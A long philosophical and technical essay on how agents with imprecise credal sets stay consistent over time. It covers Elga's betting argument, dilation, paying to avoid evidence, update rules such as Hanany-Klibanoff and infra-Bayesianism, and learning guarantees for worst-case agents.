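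Another participant, Evan LaForge, treated the two bets as one choice among four plans and ruled out refusing both. One worry is that an agent might plan to take only B and then refuse it. LaForge answered that a rational agent doesn't change its mind without new information, which is in effect resolute choice. LaForge added that the agent would have chosen that plan only if it preferred taking B alone to taking both bets. But an imprecise agent may choose B alone while finding those two plans incomparable.

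In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni proposes "binding commitments, not plans". Once the agent has committed itself and refused A, it has no choice left to make about B, so it never reaches the point at which Elga's Sally compares her two situations. DiGiovanni mentions adopting resolute choice as one way to make such a commitment. That seems to weaken the reply, because a resolute agent could still refuse B, and Elga can ask why it shouldn't. A commitment that the agent can't break does answer Elga, though the agent has to accept any disadvantages of being bound.

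Grilo also posted objections drafted by an AI model, and said that they made sense. One was that an agent which has to bind itself has conceded that its imprecise credences gave the wrong answer and needed overriding. This accurately describes Gamma-maximin in the rain tree, where the commitment forces a purchase that the rule forbids at the time. The objection is too strong for E-admissibility and maximality, because those rules permit the agent to take B after refusing A, and the commitment only removes the other permitted option. The credal set also still determines which plans the agent may commit to.

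DiGiovanni answers that even if an imprecise credence doesn't guide the choice about the second bet, it doesn't follow that nobody should have one. On this view, Elga's argument is a reason to commit to avoiding sure losses, but not a reason for altruists to act on their best guesses about which projects do the most good. Grilo responded that the argument should still move people toward precise credences if they can't make such a commitment or dislike what it implies. St Jules pointed out that people who think the evidence supports only a range would need some effort to force themselves to become precise, too.

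DiGiovanni defends commitment, but not as a requirement to stay consistent over time. In a separate post on the same page, DiGiovanni doubts that rationality requires dynamic consistency at all, and appeals to Hedden's later work on "time-slice rationality", which assesses an agent at each moment separately. This doubt is compatible with defending commitment, because an agent can have good reason tonight to bind its later self even if that later self could rationally refuse the ticket.

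## How learning gives an imprecise agent reasons to bind itself

In most of the examples so far, the agent learned which offer it faced, which gave it no evidence about the weather. An agent that expects evidence has another reason to bind itself. Its credal set will change before it chooses, and under Gamma-maximin it may then make a choice it would have rejected as part of a plan.

The standard way to update a credal set is to condition each probability function p in the set on the observation o, which gives p(· | o), and to drop any function that gave o a probability of zero. The rain agent updated this way after hearing a forecast, and its range for rain became both higher and narrower.

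The agent knew how reliable that forecaster was. Suppose instead that someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a reporter says how it landed. The reporter is right with probability r whichever way the coin lands, and the agent knows only that r is between 0.3 and 0.7. Before the report, every member of the credal set gives heads a probability of 0.5. After a report of heads, a member with reliability r gives heads a probability of

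0.5r / (0.5r + 0.5(1 − r)) = r

so the agent's range for heads is 0.3 to 0.7. After a report of tails, the same member gives heads a probability of 1 − r, and the range is again 0.3 to 0.7. Whatever the reporter says, the agent goes from an exact credence to a wide range. Statisticians call this dilation. In a more extreme example of Walley's, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way at all. Seeing the first toss widens the agent's credence in heads on the second from exactly 1/2 to everything from 0 to 1.

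The report isn't a loss of information according to any member of the agent's set, even though the agent seems to know less after hearing it. A report of heads is evidence for heads according to the member with r = 0.7, and evidence for tails according to the member with r = 0.3. The members differed about the reporter all along, but this didn't affect their credences about the coin until the reporter spoke.

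### The plan and the later choice

Suppose the agent can bet on the coin after hearing the report. The agent wins $100 if the coin landed heads and loses $90 if it landed tails. Molinari (2023) uses the same stakes in a similar case in *Trust the Evidence*. The agent has four simple plans.

| Plan | Expected gain | At r = 0.3 | At r = 0.5 | At r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the report | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
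| Bet only after a report of heads | 95r − 45 | −16.5 | 2.5 | 21.5 |
| Bet only after a report of tails | 50 − 95r | 21.5 | 2.5 | −16.5 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gamma-maximin selects the first plan. But after a report of heads, betting has an expected gain of 190r − 90, which could be as low as −$33, so an agent following the rule would refuse. The worst case after a report of tails is the same, so it would refuse then too. The agent can foresee this. Unless it binds itself, it will never bet, and under every member of its set, the expected value of never betting is $5 lower than that of always betting.

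E-admissibility and maximality also forbid the plan of never betting, but they permit the agent to bet or refuse after either report. As in the cases without new evidence, both rules still permit the planned choice when the time comes, as long as every member gives the observation some chance. So only an agent that follows Gamma-maximin might have to break its rule to keep to its plan.

Grünwald and Halpern describe an agent that has to predict whether an event will happen. It knows that the event has a probability of 2/3, and it will first see one of two signals, which could be related to the event in any way. Under Gamma-maximin, its best plan is to predict the event whatever the signal, which gives it a 1/3 chance of being wrong. But after either signal, its range of probabilities for the event is 0 to 1, so it tosses a fair coin to make its prediction and is wrong half the time.

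### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern use the games against a bookie mentioned earlier to explain the inconsistency. In the first game, the bookie picks a member of the credal set, then both players see the observation, and then the agent acts. In the second, both players see the observation before the bookie picks. The agent's equilibrium strategy in the first game is the plan that Gamma-maximin selects in advance, and in the second game it is the choice that Gamma-maximin selects after conditioning.

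In the coin example, a bookie who has to set the reporter's reliability in advance can't hurt an agent that always bets, because the bet is worth $5 at any reliability. Both players learn from the report, but the bookie gains more from it if the bookie hears it before setting the reliability. The bookie can then choose 0.3 after a report of heads and 0.7 after a report of tails, and betting loses $33 on average after either report.

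Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency, because in each game the same strategy is right before and after the observation. That seems correct, but the agent still has to decide which game resembles its situation. As they note, most agents don't face a bookie at all. If the reporter has one reliability that doesn't depend on the report, the first game is the better model. An agent that guarded against the second bookie would treat heads as having a probability of 0.3 after either report, and therefore 0.3 overall, even though it knows the coin is fair.

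Their condition for conditioning to be the best plan rules out this kind of conflict. The credal set must contain every probability function that combines one member's probabilities for the observations with some member's conditional probabilities after each observation, possibly a different member each time. Economists call such sets rectangular. An agent with a rectangular set that conditions each member and then applies Gamma-maximin follows a best plan in any decision. If every member also gives every observation some chance, the best plans and the best later choices are the same. The coin agent's set isn't rectangular, because it leaves out the combination that would make heads 30% likely.

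The agent can also ignore the observation if its set meets another condition. For every probability distribution that the set allows for the thing at stake, some member must have that distribution and treat the observation as irrelevant. The coin agent's set meets this condition, because the member with r = 0.5 treats the coin as fair and the report as irrelevant. No plan that uses the report can then guarantee more than the best plan that ignores it. Grünwald and Halpern stress in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that this can happen even when the information is relevant to the prediction. Here the report is relevant according to every member except the one with r = 0.5.

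If the agent knew that the reporter's reliability was between 0.6 and 0.9, it should listen. The bet would be worth at least $24 after a report of heads and at most −$14 after a report of tails. Betting only after a report of heads would be worth at least $12, and an agent using Gamma-maximin would follow this plan after either report. This set isn't rectangular either, so conditioning can be the best plan for a particular bet even when the general condition isn't met.

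Sometimes neither conditioning nor ignoring the observation is best. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. You pick Door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat. You don't know how the host chooses when both of the other doors hide goats, so your credal set includes every possible habit. Always switching to the remaining door wins two times in three, whatever the host's habit. Grünwald and Halpern add a tiny penalty for switching, which doesn't change the best plan. If you ignored which door the host opened, you would stay with Door 1 to avoid the penalty, and win one time in three. If you conditioned on it, your credence that the car is behind Door 1 would range from 0 to 1/2. Gamma-maximin would then have you switch only about half the time, because this slightly lowers your worst-case loss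 at that point. You would win about half the time.

Grünwald and Halpern also test update rules for calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast is 30%. To extend this to credal sets, they group the observations that lead to the same updated opinion. That opinion should match what the original set implies, given that one of those observations occurs. The coin agent fails this test. Both reports lead to a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for heads, but the probability of heads given that one report or the other occurs is exactly 0.5. An agent that ignored the report would pass. If the credal set is convex, there is always a way to group the observations so that conditioning on the group passes. If the set is also rectangular, ordinary conditioning passes.

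### Paying to avoid evidence

A precise agent never has a reason to avoid free evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 by comparing two values. If the agent has to choose now, the best it can do is

max over a of Σ p(o) × Eₚ(a | o), summed over all observations o

If it can learn first, it expects to get

Σ p(o) × max over a of Eₚ(a | o), summed over all observations o

The second value is at least as large because the agent can choose the best option for each observation instead of using one option for all of them, which is also why expected utility maximization endorses itself. The theorem assumes that the agent will condition on what it learns, and that learning costs nothing and doesn't change the utilities of the options. A precise agent that thinks the reporter is 70% reliable expects to gain $21.50 from the coin bet if it hears the report first and $5 if it doesn't,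 so it would pay up to $16.50 to hear the report. One that thinks the reporter is 50% reliable wouldn't pay to hear the report or to avoid it.

The theorem fails for imprecise agents. Suppose an agent that follows Gamma-maximin can't bind itself, and may either bet now or hear the report and then decide. It foresees that it would refuse the bet after either report, so listening is worth $0, while betting now is worth $5. Gamma-maximin therefore requires it to pay any price below $5 to avoid free evidence. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined this kind of behavior in "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008). Seidenfeld regards it as a reason to reject Gamma-maximin rather than credal sets.

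Maximality permits the agent to pay but doesn't require it. Since the rule doesn't determine what the agent will do after the report, Molinari compares sets of options. One set rules out another only if two conditions hold:

- For every option in the losing set, some option in the winning set is better under every member of the credal set.
- Every option in the winning set is better, under every member, than some option in the losing set.

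Suppose the agent can pay $1 to avoid the report and then bet, which is worth $4. If it listens, it may bet, which is worth $5, or refuse, which is worth 0. Neither paying nor listening rules out the other, because listening could lead to refusing, which is worse than paying $1 and betting, or to betting, which is better. Molinari notes that there are several ways to extend rules for credal sets to sequences of choices, and that all of them sometimes permit paying to avoid free evidence.

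Bradley and Steele reply, in "Can Free Evidence Be Bad?" (2016), that an agent using a sequential version of maximality is always permitted to accept free evidence, even if it is also permitted to pay to avoid it. This resembles their defense against Elga and has the same weakness, since an agent choosing how its later self will decide wants to avoid the mistakes its decision rule permits as well as those it requires.

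An agent that can bind itself has a better option than avoiding evidence. It can plan to ignore what it learns, so any plan it could follow without the evidence is still available with it. Paying $1 to avoid the report and then betting is therefore $1 worse, under every member of the set, than listening and betting anyway. If binding is free, all three rules forbid paying to avoid evidence, so long as the agent applies them to whole plans. The failure of Good's theorem therefore seems to show that an imprecise agent needs some way to commit itself, not that it should prefer ignorance. In the Monty Hall problem, binding yourself to switch would raise your chance of winning from about 1/2 to 2/3, while not knowing which door the host opened wouldn't help.

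Becoming precise would work too. If the coin agent adopted a reliability of 0.5 before the report, it would ignore the report and take the bet. That prior is the least favorable one for any bet on the coin alone, because it makes the report worthless. But, as in earlier cases, the prior would also settle choices that a plan leaves open, such as whether to pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the reporter is right.

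### Trusting a better informed successor

Roger White also argued in 2010 that dilation prevents an imprecise agent from trusting its later self, at least in the usual sense. According to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, if you defer to someone, your credence in a claim, conditional on their having a credence of s in it, should also be s. A precise agent that is sure it will condition on true evidence defers to its later self in this way. But the coin agent's present credence in heads is exactly 0.5, even though it is certain that its later range will be 0.3 to 0.7.

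The usual reply is that the agent's opinion includes more than the range. The members of its later credal set that give heads a high probability also give a high probability to the reporter being reliable if the report was heads, and to the reporter being unreliable if it was tails. So the two possible later sets differ even though their ranges for heads are the same. In *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, Molinari (2024) proves that an agent certain to update by conditioning satisfies Identity Reflection, which says that conditional on its later self having a given credal set, the agent's own set is that set. Learning the whole later set would tell the coin agent what the reporter said, but learning only the range for heads would tell it nothing new.

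Sarah Moss proposed a weaker principle that is easier to apply. It requires only that the agent's present values for a claim, conditional on its later range, lie within that range. The coin agent satisfies this, since 0.5 is between 0.3 and 0.7. Molinari shows that the principle can fail if the credal set has gaps. If the agent's only candidates for the reliability were 0.4 and 0.6, those would also be its later values for heads, and its present value of 0.5 would not be among them.

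For decisions, Molinari suggests a principle called Strong Total Trust. Here, an agent finds a gamble desirable if the gamble has a positive expected value under every member of the agent's credal set. The agent trusts its successor if, conditional on the successor finding a gamble desirable, the agent finds it desirable too. Agents that update by conditioning always trust their better-informed successors in this sense, because if a gamble has a positive expected value after each of several observations, its expected value given that one of them occurs is an average of positive numbers.

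An agent can trust its successor in this way and still limit the successor's discretion. Suppose the agent has a default option, and the successor may switch to the alternative only if every member of its updated set favors switching. Molinari proves that the agent always prefers this arrangement to keeping the default no matter what, as long as there is some chance of a switch. In the coin example, the default would be to bet. After either report, some members still favor betting, so the successor keeps the default and the agent gets its $5. If the agent later learned that the reporter was at least 60% reliable and had reported tails, every member would favor refusing, and the successor could switch. This form of commitment seems sensible for agents that follow E-admissibility or maximality. It is less natural under Gamma-maximin, because the successor would consider the worst case alone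 enough reason to switch. Molinari acknowledges that defenders of Gamma-maximin may not accept this definition of a desirable gamble, and leaves open how to extend the result to choices among more than two options.

Strong Total Trust also allows an agent to defer to experts who aren't sure how good they are. Suppose three scientists each favor a different one of three hypotheses, giving it a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The most accurate scientist is whoever favors the true hypothesis. If you learned that the most accurate scientist favored the first hypothesis, you would know it was true, so your credence in it would be 1 rather than the scientist's 0.8. Reflection and Identity Reflection both fail here, but Strong Total Trust can still hold.

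The successor doesn't have to be precise, and precision can count against it. Molinari illustrates this with Lucy, who gets her news only from strongly pro-Democrat newspapers. They report election polls only when the results look good for the Democrats. If Lucy reads about the polls, her credence in a Democratic win is 0.9. Otherwise she has almost no evidence, and her credence ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. Tom reads the same papers, but if they don't mention the polls, he adopts a credence of 0.5. Martha has the same range as Lucy, conditional on the papers not mentioning the polls.

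In Molinari's account, Martha values someone's judgment if, for any option and any member of her credal set, that person could choose in a way that is at least as good as that option, according to that member. The person "could" choose any option that is E-admissible for them after seeing the news. Lucy passes this test but Tom doesn't. For example, if there is no news of the polls, Tom's only permitted choice is to spend 40 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win. This is a bad purchase according to the member of Martha's set that gives the Democrats a 1% chance. Lucy could refuse the ticket. Under some technical conditions, the most opinionated people who pass the test are exactly those whose credal sets Martha would adopt if she learned them. So someone fails if they are more precise than Martha would be on the same evidence.

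Imprecise successors pass this test easily because it considers what they could choose, not what they will choose. Even a successor whose credal set allowed every option would pass. Molinari recognizes this and therefore adds a preference for more opinionated successors. But if the agent knows how its successor will pick among permitted options, it can use that knowledge to choose between successors. For example, the coin agent may know that it always refuses a bet when in doubt. It would then prefer a successor with a precise reliability of 0.5, who will take the bet, to an imprecise one that keeps this habit. An imprecise successor that the agent has bound to take this bet would do equally well, and could still use its full credal set for other decisions.

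## Update rules that keep the set and the plan

An agent needs to bind its successor only if the successor would otherwise choose differently. Under Gamma-maximin the successor often would, because conditioning every member of the credal set can change which option has the best worst case. Some economists and AI researchers have looked for update rules that prevent this.

In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) use a version of Ellsberg's urn to show the difficulty. The urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow. The agent's credences in red run from 1/4 to 5/12. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red, and a correct bet pays 1.

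The plan the agent should make depends on what a yellow ball pays. If yellow pays nothing, Gamma-maximin favors betting on black, which wins with probability 1/3, over betting on red, whose probability of winning could be as low as 1/4. If yellow pays 1 whatever the bet, Gamma-maximin favors red. A bet on red then pays 1 with probability 2/3, because it loses only if the ball is black, while the probability that a bet on black pays 1 could be as low as 7/12.

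If the ball isn't yellow, the two games are identical from then on, so an agent that considers only what can still happen must bet the same way in both and break one of its plans. An agent that conditions its credal set gives black a probability of at least 4/9 and red a probability of at least 3/7, so it bets on black in both games.

The agent therefore has to give up one of three requirements. It can be dynamically inconsistent, or it can let the payoff for a yellow ball affect its bet after it learns that the ball isn't yellow, which violates the requirement economists call consequentialism. Or it can care about when uncertainty is resolved as well as about what each plan pays in each state. The agent that averaged the worst cases of separate problems did this, and it preferred a guaranteed 5 to a guaranteed 6. Hanany and Klibanoff cite several proofs that an agent which meets all three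 requirements in general must maximize expected utility and condition on what it learns.

E-admissibility and maximality have less need of repair, since under either rule the planned option usually remains permitted after conditioning.

### Enlarging the credal set

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the conflict never arises if the credal set is rectangular, the condition that Grünwald and Halpern also use. In symbols, if the agent will learn which of the events E₁ to Eₙ has happened, then for any members P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ the set must also contain

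Q(A) = Σ P₀(Eᵢ) × Pᵢ(A | Eᵢ), summed over the events Eᵢ

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022), in *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, propose adding members to the set until it is rectangular. They consider a government whose experts disagree, for example about the climate. The government follows the experts if they are unanimous, and otherwise picks the policy with the highest minimum expected utility. Each added member agrees with some original expert about how likely the events are, and with some original expert, possibly a different one for each event, about what would follow from that event.

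When a fair coin determines the rain agent's kind of ticket and the price is random, the enlarged set includes a function that gives rain a probability of 0.3 if the ticket is on rain and 0.7 if it is against rain, as though the coin could affect the weather. The best plan under the enlarged set is to buy either ticket only below 0.3. The agent will carry out this plan, since a conditioning agent would have done the same anyway. But under every member of the original set, the plan's expected value is 0.02 lower than that of buying below 0.5. Enlarging the set makes sense if the kind of ticket might be a clue to the weather. Otherwise, the agent becomes consistent by giving up the better plan.

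Bastianello and colleagues have an example where the loss is larger. A new virus may be deadly, a false alarm or an ordinary seasonal flu. All the experts give "deadly" a probability of 1/3, but "false alarm" could have any probability from 1/90 to 59/90. A lockdown makes the government popular only if the virus is deadly, and staying open makes it popular only if it isn't. The experts all favor staying open, which succeeds with probability 2/3.

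The government will soon learn whether the virus is the flu. If it isn't, the probability that it is deadly will range from about 34% to 97%, and Gamma-maximin will recommend a lockdown. To avoid that reversal, the government enlarges its set of probability functions beforehand. The new set includes a function on which the virus has a 96% chance of being deadly. The worst-case chance of success is now about 12% for a lockdown and 4% for staying open, so the government locks down at once.

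Bastianello and colleagues present this as a cautious response to the uncertainty that remains if the virus isn't the flu. It seems hard to defend as a way of following the experts, who all think it halves the chance of success. The experts would also prefer the government not to receive the news if the prospect of receiving it has this effect. Bastianello and colleagues note that the government could avoid inconsistency by picking one expert, but they prefer to keep several opinions if there is no objective way to find the best one. In this example, picking any of the original experts would have kept the country open.

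### Letting the plan select the members

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the plan and change which members the agent updates. Their rule conditions only some of the functions in the set, and the selection depends on the plan and on the alternatives to it:

1. Find the members under which the planned choice is the best available, holding fixed what the plan would have done if the observation had been different.
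2. Condition at least one of these members.
3. Add other conditioned members if the planned choice does at least as well under them.

The planned choice then still has the best worst case. They prove that such a selection always exists if every member of the set gives the observation a positive probability and the available options form a closed, bounded and convex set. In the urn game, if yellow pays nothing, black's probability ranges from 1/2 to 4/7 in the largest set the rule allows, and the agent bets on black. If yellow pays 1, the range is 4/9 to 1/2, and the agent bets on red.

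The seemingly simpler rule of giving black a probability of exactly 1/2 in both games fails if the agent can also take a guaranteed 19/36 after learning the ball isn't yellow. The original plans are still best, but to carry them out the agent now needs black to have a probability of at least 19/36 in one game and at most 17/36 in the other, so no single updated set works for both. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule of this kind can always preserve the plan unless it takes account of which options are available.

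For the rain agent, a threshold of 0.5 for buying a ticket on rain is best only under the member with p = 0.5, and it does at least as well under members with higher values of p. So the agent can keep a range of 0.5 to 0.7 if the coin produces a ticket on rain, and 0.3 to 0.5 if it produces a ticket against rain. This preserves the plan, but it lets a coin toss change the agent's opinion about the weather. Suppose the coin produces a ticket on rain, and someone then unexpectedly offers a choice between a free ticket on rain and a sure 0.45. The agent would take the ticket, because it has dropped the members under which the ticket is worth less than that.

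### Keeping the value of the other branch

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets the agent keep its whole range of credences. They developed it for AI systems that must act in a world too complex for them to model exactly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for problems with finitely many outcomes.

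An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of pairs (m, b). The measure m assigns weights to the possible outcomes, as a probability function does, except that the weights needn't add up to 1. The constant b is an amount of utility. Under each pair, an option f has the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of the utilities f would produce in the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's weight. The agent chooses the option whose lowest value over all the pairs is highest. An ordinary credal set is the special case where the weights in every measure add up to 1 and every constant is 0.

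When the agent observes L, it changes each pair as follows, where g is what its plan would have brought if L had not happened:

(m, b) → (m restricted to L, b + m(g outside L))

Conditioning would discard the branch that didn't occur. This rule keeps that branch's expected utility as part of the constant.

In the ticket example, the agent plans to buy either kind of ticket at any price below 0.5, and then learns that the ticket is on rain. Each member of its set keeps its probability p of rain, with a total weight of one half. The other branch, with a ticket against rain, would have been worth (1 − p) × 0.5 − 0.125 on average, and half of that goes into the constant. The table shows how the agent then values three thresholds for the ticket on rain.

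| Probability of rain | Constant | Buy below 0.3 | Buy below 0.5 | Buy below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1125 | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.115 |
| 0.7 | 0.0125 | 0.095 | 0.125 | 0.135 |

The agent still buys at any price below 0.5, which guarantees 0.125. If it bought only below 0.3, its worst case would be p = 0.7, where the ticket against rain would have been a poor one. A conditioning agent would ignore the constants, so its worst case would be p = 0.3 and it would buy only below 0.3.

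The result holds for any plan and any credal set. Suppose the plan produces f if L happens and g if it doesn't. Beforehand, the agent values the plan at

min over p of [Eₚ(f on L) + Eₚ(g off L)]

After the agent observes L, the measure supplies the first term and the constant the second. Each member's sum is the same as before the observation, so the minimum is too. If some other choice on L now had a higher minimum, the plan that included it would have had a higher minimum from the start. Finally, the agent shifts and rescales all its pairs together so that an option with utility 0 everywhere has value 0 and one with utility 1 everywhere has value 1, which doesn't change how it ranks its options.

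Hanany and Klibanoff's update rule keeps the best choice ranked first but may change the order of the others. They proved that no rule whose result is only a new credal set can always preserve the whole order. The constants allow the infra-Bayesian rule to always preserve it.

The weights also retain information that conditioning loses. Suppose one member gave the observation a probability of 0.6 and another gave it 0.02. A conditioning agent treats the two conditioned members alike. Under the infra-Bayesian rule, the second keeps a weight of only 0.02, so the agent's current choice has little effect on its value under that member.

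Kosoy credits the update rule to a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, and regards infra-Bayesianism's main novelty as combining imprecise probability with the theory of how agents learn by acting. As Pires explains, Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent assumes some outcome on the excluded branch, then ranks its options as it would have ranked them beforehand with that outcome included. Gilboa and Schmeidler favored assuming the best possible prize, as a suitably pessimistic choice for an agent averse to unknown probabilities. With the tickets, this version wouldn't preserve the plan. Every member gives the excluded branch a probability of one half, so the constant would be the same for every member and the agent would buy only below 0.3. To keep its plan, the agent has to assume the outcome that the plan would have produced on the excluded branch.

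An agent that updates this way doesn't need a binding device. In the rain example with two possible offers at 0.4, a conditioning agent that had bound itself to buy would later have paid up to 0.1 to be released. The infra-Bayesian agent would pay up to 0.3 to be allowed to buy, because refusing could leave it with half of a plan that does badly if it rains.

The agent doesn't become precise either. With random prices, its plan is worth 0.125 whatever the chance of rain, so the plan provides no hedge if the agent is unexpectedly offered a choice between a free ticket on rain and a sure 0.45. The agent therefore takes the sure 0.45, whereas an agent with a prior of 0.5 would take the ticket.

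### The price of remembering

The rule requires the agent to keep track of events that can no longer happen, which can lead to strange choices. Suppose the ticket against rain would have had ten times the price and prize. The best plan is now to buy the small ticket on rain below 0.7, and the large ticket against rain below 0.3 per unit of prize. The coin lands and the agent is offered the small ticket at 0.65. It buys the ticket, even though its credence in rain could be as low as 0.3. The purchase hedges against the loss that rain would have caused if the agent had bought the large ticket, but the large ticket is no longer available.

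This is Elga's objection to keeping a plan for its own sake. The infra-Bayesian agent has a better answer than a merely resolute agent does, because its present evaluation favors the purchase. But someone who thinks an agent shouldn't care about the missing ticket will consider that evaluation faulty.

The constants also depend on the agent's goals, so two agents with the same evidence and the same credal set will store different constants if they value outcomes differently or made different plans for the other branch. They can share their original sets and what they have observed, but neither can simply adopt the other's updated state. An agent that has forgotten its plan, or never worked out what it would have done on the other branch, can't calculate the constants.

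Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, describes an intuition that conflicts with dynamic consistency. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue. They then learn that the ball drawn isn't green. This suggests that the urn has more blue balls than green ones, so they might now prefer blue. Suleymanov's rule allows this change. It keeps only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability, picks the one closest to the agent's original best guess and conditions it on the observation. If the possibilities include an urn with 60 blue balls, blue ends up with a probability of 2/3.

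Suleymanov offers the rule mainly to explain how people depart from Bayesian updating, and it is less convincing as advice. Suppose the urn is equally likely to have 60 blue balls or none. After learning that the ball isn't green, a Bayesian gives the urn with 60 blue balls a probability of 3/4. Blue then has a probability of 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, the same as red, so the Bayesian is indifferent between them. This calculation already includes the inference about the urn, so an agent who uses that inference as a reason to prefer blue counts the evidence twice.

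### Updateless agents and mistaken starting points

Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it follows the policy it initially favored, whatever it later learns. An agent that uses the infra-Bayesian rule makes the same choices as an updateless agent that applies Gamma-maximin to policies. It can still respond to evidence, because a policy can prescribe different actions after different observations, but it doesn't reconsider how much each possibility should have mattered at the start.

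Such an agent is reflectively stable in the ticket example. Before the coin lands, it wants its successor to buy the ticket for less than 0.5, and afterwards the successor wants the same. But this stability is weak evidence that the agent chooses well. The agent uses its own method to judge that method, as Lewis's crystal-gazer does, and an agent that started with a foolish credal set would be just as stable.

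An updateless agent can keep acting on a mistaken initial estimate. The agent described earlier gave a 10% chance to a seller with only tickets on rain, otherwise expected an even mix, and so planned to buy tickets on rain below 0.45. A second agent has the same credences about rain but gives such a seller a 90% chance, so its best plan is to buy them below 0.3. Both then learn for certain that the seller has only tickets on rain. If they conditioned, they would both use a threshold of 0.3. Because they are updateless, they keep their different thresholds, even though they now agree about the seller and the weather. If 10% was a bad estimate, the first agent never corrects for it when deciding whether to buy.

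A precise agent doesn't have this problem here. With a prior of 0.5 for rain, it buys tickets on rain below 0.5 however likely it thought this seller was, because each branch adds a separate term to the plan's expected utility. Under a worst-case rule, the probability of one branch affects the best choice in another. The updateless agent could guard against a bad estimate by starting with a wide range of probabilities for the seller. But the wider that range, the closer its plan gets to buying below 0.3, and the less it gains from planning ahead.

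The agent also has a reason to depart from its initial policy if it has since found a mistake in its calculations or thought of a possibility it had overlooked. Dynamic consistency is attractive when the agent has only learned something it had planned for, but much less so when it has discovered that its starting set was wrong.

### What such agents can learn

Defenders of infra-Bayesianism can reply that an agent with a rich enough set of hypotheses will learn over time. Each hypothesis can describe only part of the world, such as that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7 each day. The agent can also give ordinary probabilities to several such hypotheses, then take the worst case within each and average those worst cases by probability.

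Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove when an agent can learn from hypotheses of this sort. In their setting, the agent acts repeatedly, and each hypothesis gives a convex set of possible probability functions for the result of each action. The environment can choose a different function from the set every time, and can use what the agent has done so far to make the choice as harmful as possible. The agent's regret is the shortfall between what it earns and what it could have guaranteed in every round if it had known that the hypothesis was true:

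regret = T × (best guaranteed reward per round) − expected total reward over T rounds

They define a quantity that measures the trade-off between earning reward now and learning which hypothesis is true, and use it to bound the regret from above and below. The bounds aren't tight, but they determine for which sets of hypotheses the regret over T rounds can grow more slowly than T raised to some power below 1, so that the average shortfall per round goes to zero. For environments with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they prove a regret bound that grows like H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The earlier bound grew like T^(2/3).

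Suppose the rain agent sees only tickets on rain and has a true hypothesis that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7 each day. That hypothesis guarantees 0.045 a day. If the chance is in fact always between 0.6 and 0.7, and the agent also has a hypothesis with that narrower range, it can eventually average at least about 0.18, so the worst case of its widest hypothesis doesn't limit its long-run average. This result requires at least one of the agent's hypotheses to be true, and the algorithm that achieves it isn't computationally efficient. The theorem also uses ordinary credal sets without constants, so it supports worst-case learning more than it supports the update rule.

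Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, proves a related result about a learner that may predict several answers at once. A prediction counts as correct if one of the answers is right and the true hypothesis allows all of them. Depending on the set of hypotheses, the lowest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee over N rounds is constant, proportional to √N, or equal to N, up to logarithmic factors.

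Aryal and colleagues report experiments instead of theorems. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One pays 1 with probability 0.7, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. If the world is risky, the machine that pays more often also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which machine pays more often, but takes the worst case over whether the world is risky.

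| Worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian with a 99% prior for risky | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian with a 1% prior for risky | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian with a 1% prior for risky | 0.4 |

So the infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. In the mostly safe worlds, each use of the worse machine adds 0.4 to the regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to using it 99 times to avoid a danger that was almost never there.

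### When the environment predicts the policy

The match between Gamma-maximin policies and precise agents' policies has so far depended on an environment that doesn't react to the policy itself. Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. The predictor sees the policy's probability of taking only the closed box, and is right with probability α. Raising that probability by ε adds 10(2α − 1)ε dollars to the expected contents of the closed box and reduces the expected money from the open box by ε dollars. So taking only the closed box is best if α is above 0.55, and the agent did this in their simulations.

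The result doesn't depend on imprecision, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The infra-Bayesian agent adopts the same policy as a precise agent that chooses its policy in advance, but a different one from a precise agent that uses causal decision theory once the boxes are filled.

Even the match with a precise policy can fail if the predictor penalizes randomizing. In the earlier choice between a free ticket on rain, a free ticket against rain and a sure 0.4, tossing a coin between the tickets was worth 0.5 and was optimal for a prior of 0.5. If a predictor makes both tickets worthless when it expects the agent to toss a coin, gamma-maximin selects the sure 0.4, which isn't the best policy under any prior. The minimax theorem no longer applies because a mixture of two policies is no longer worth the average of their separate values.

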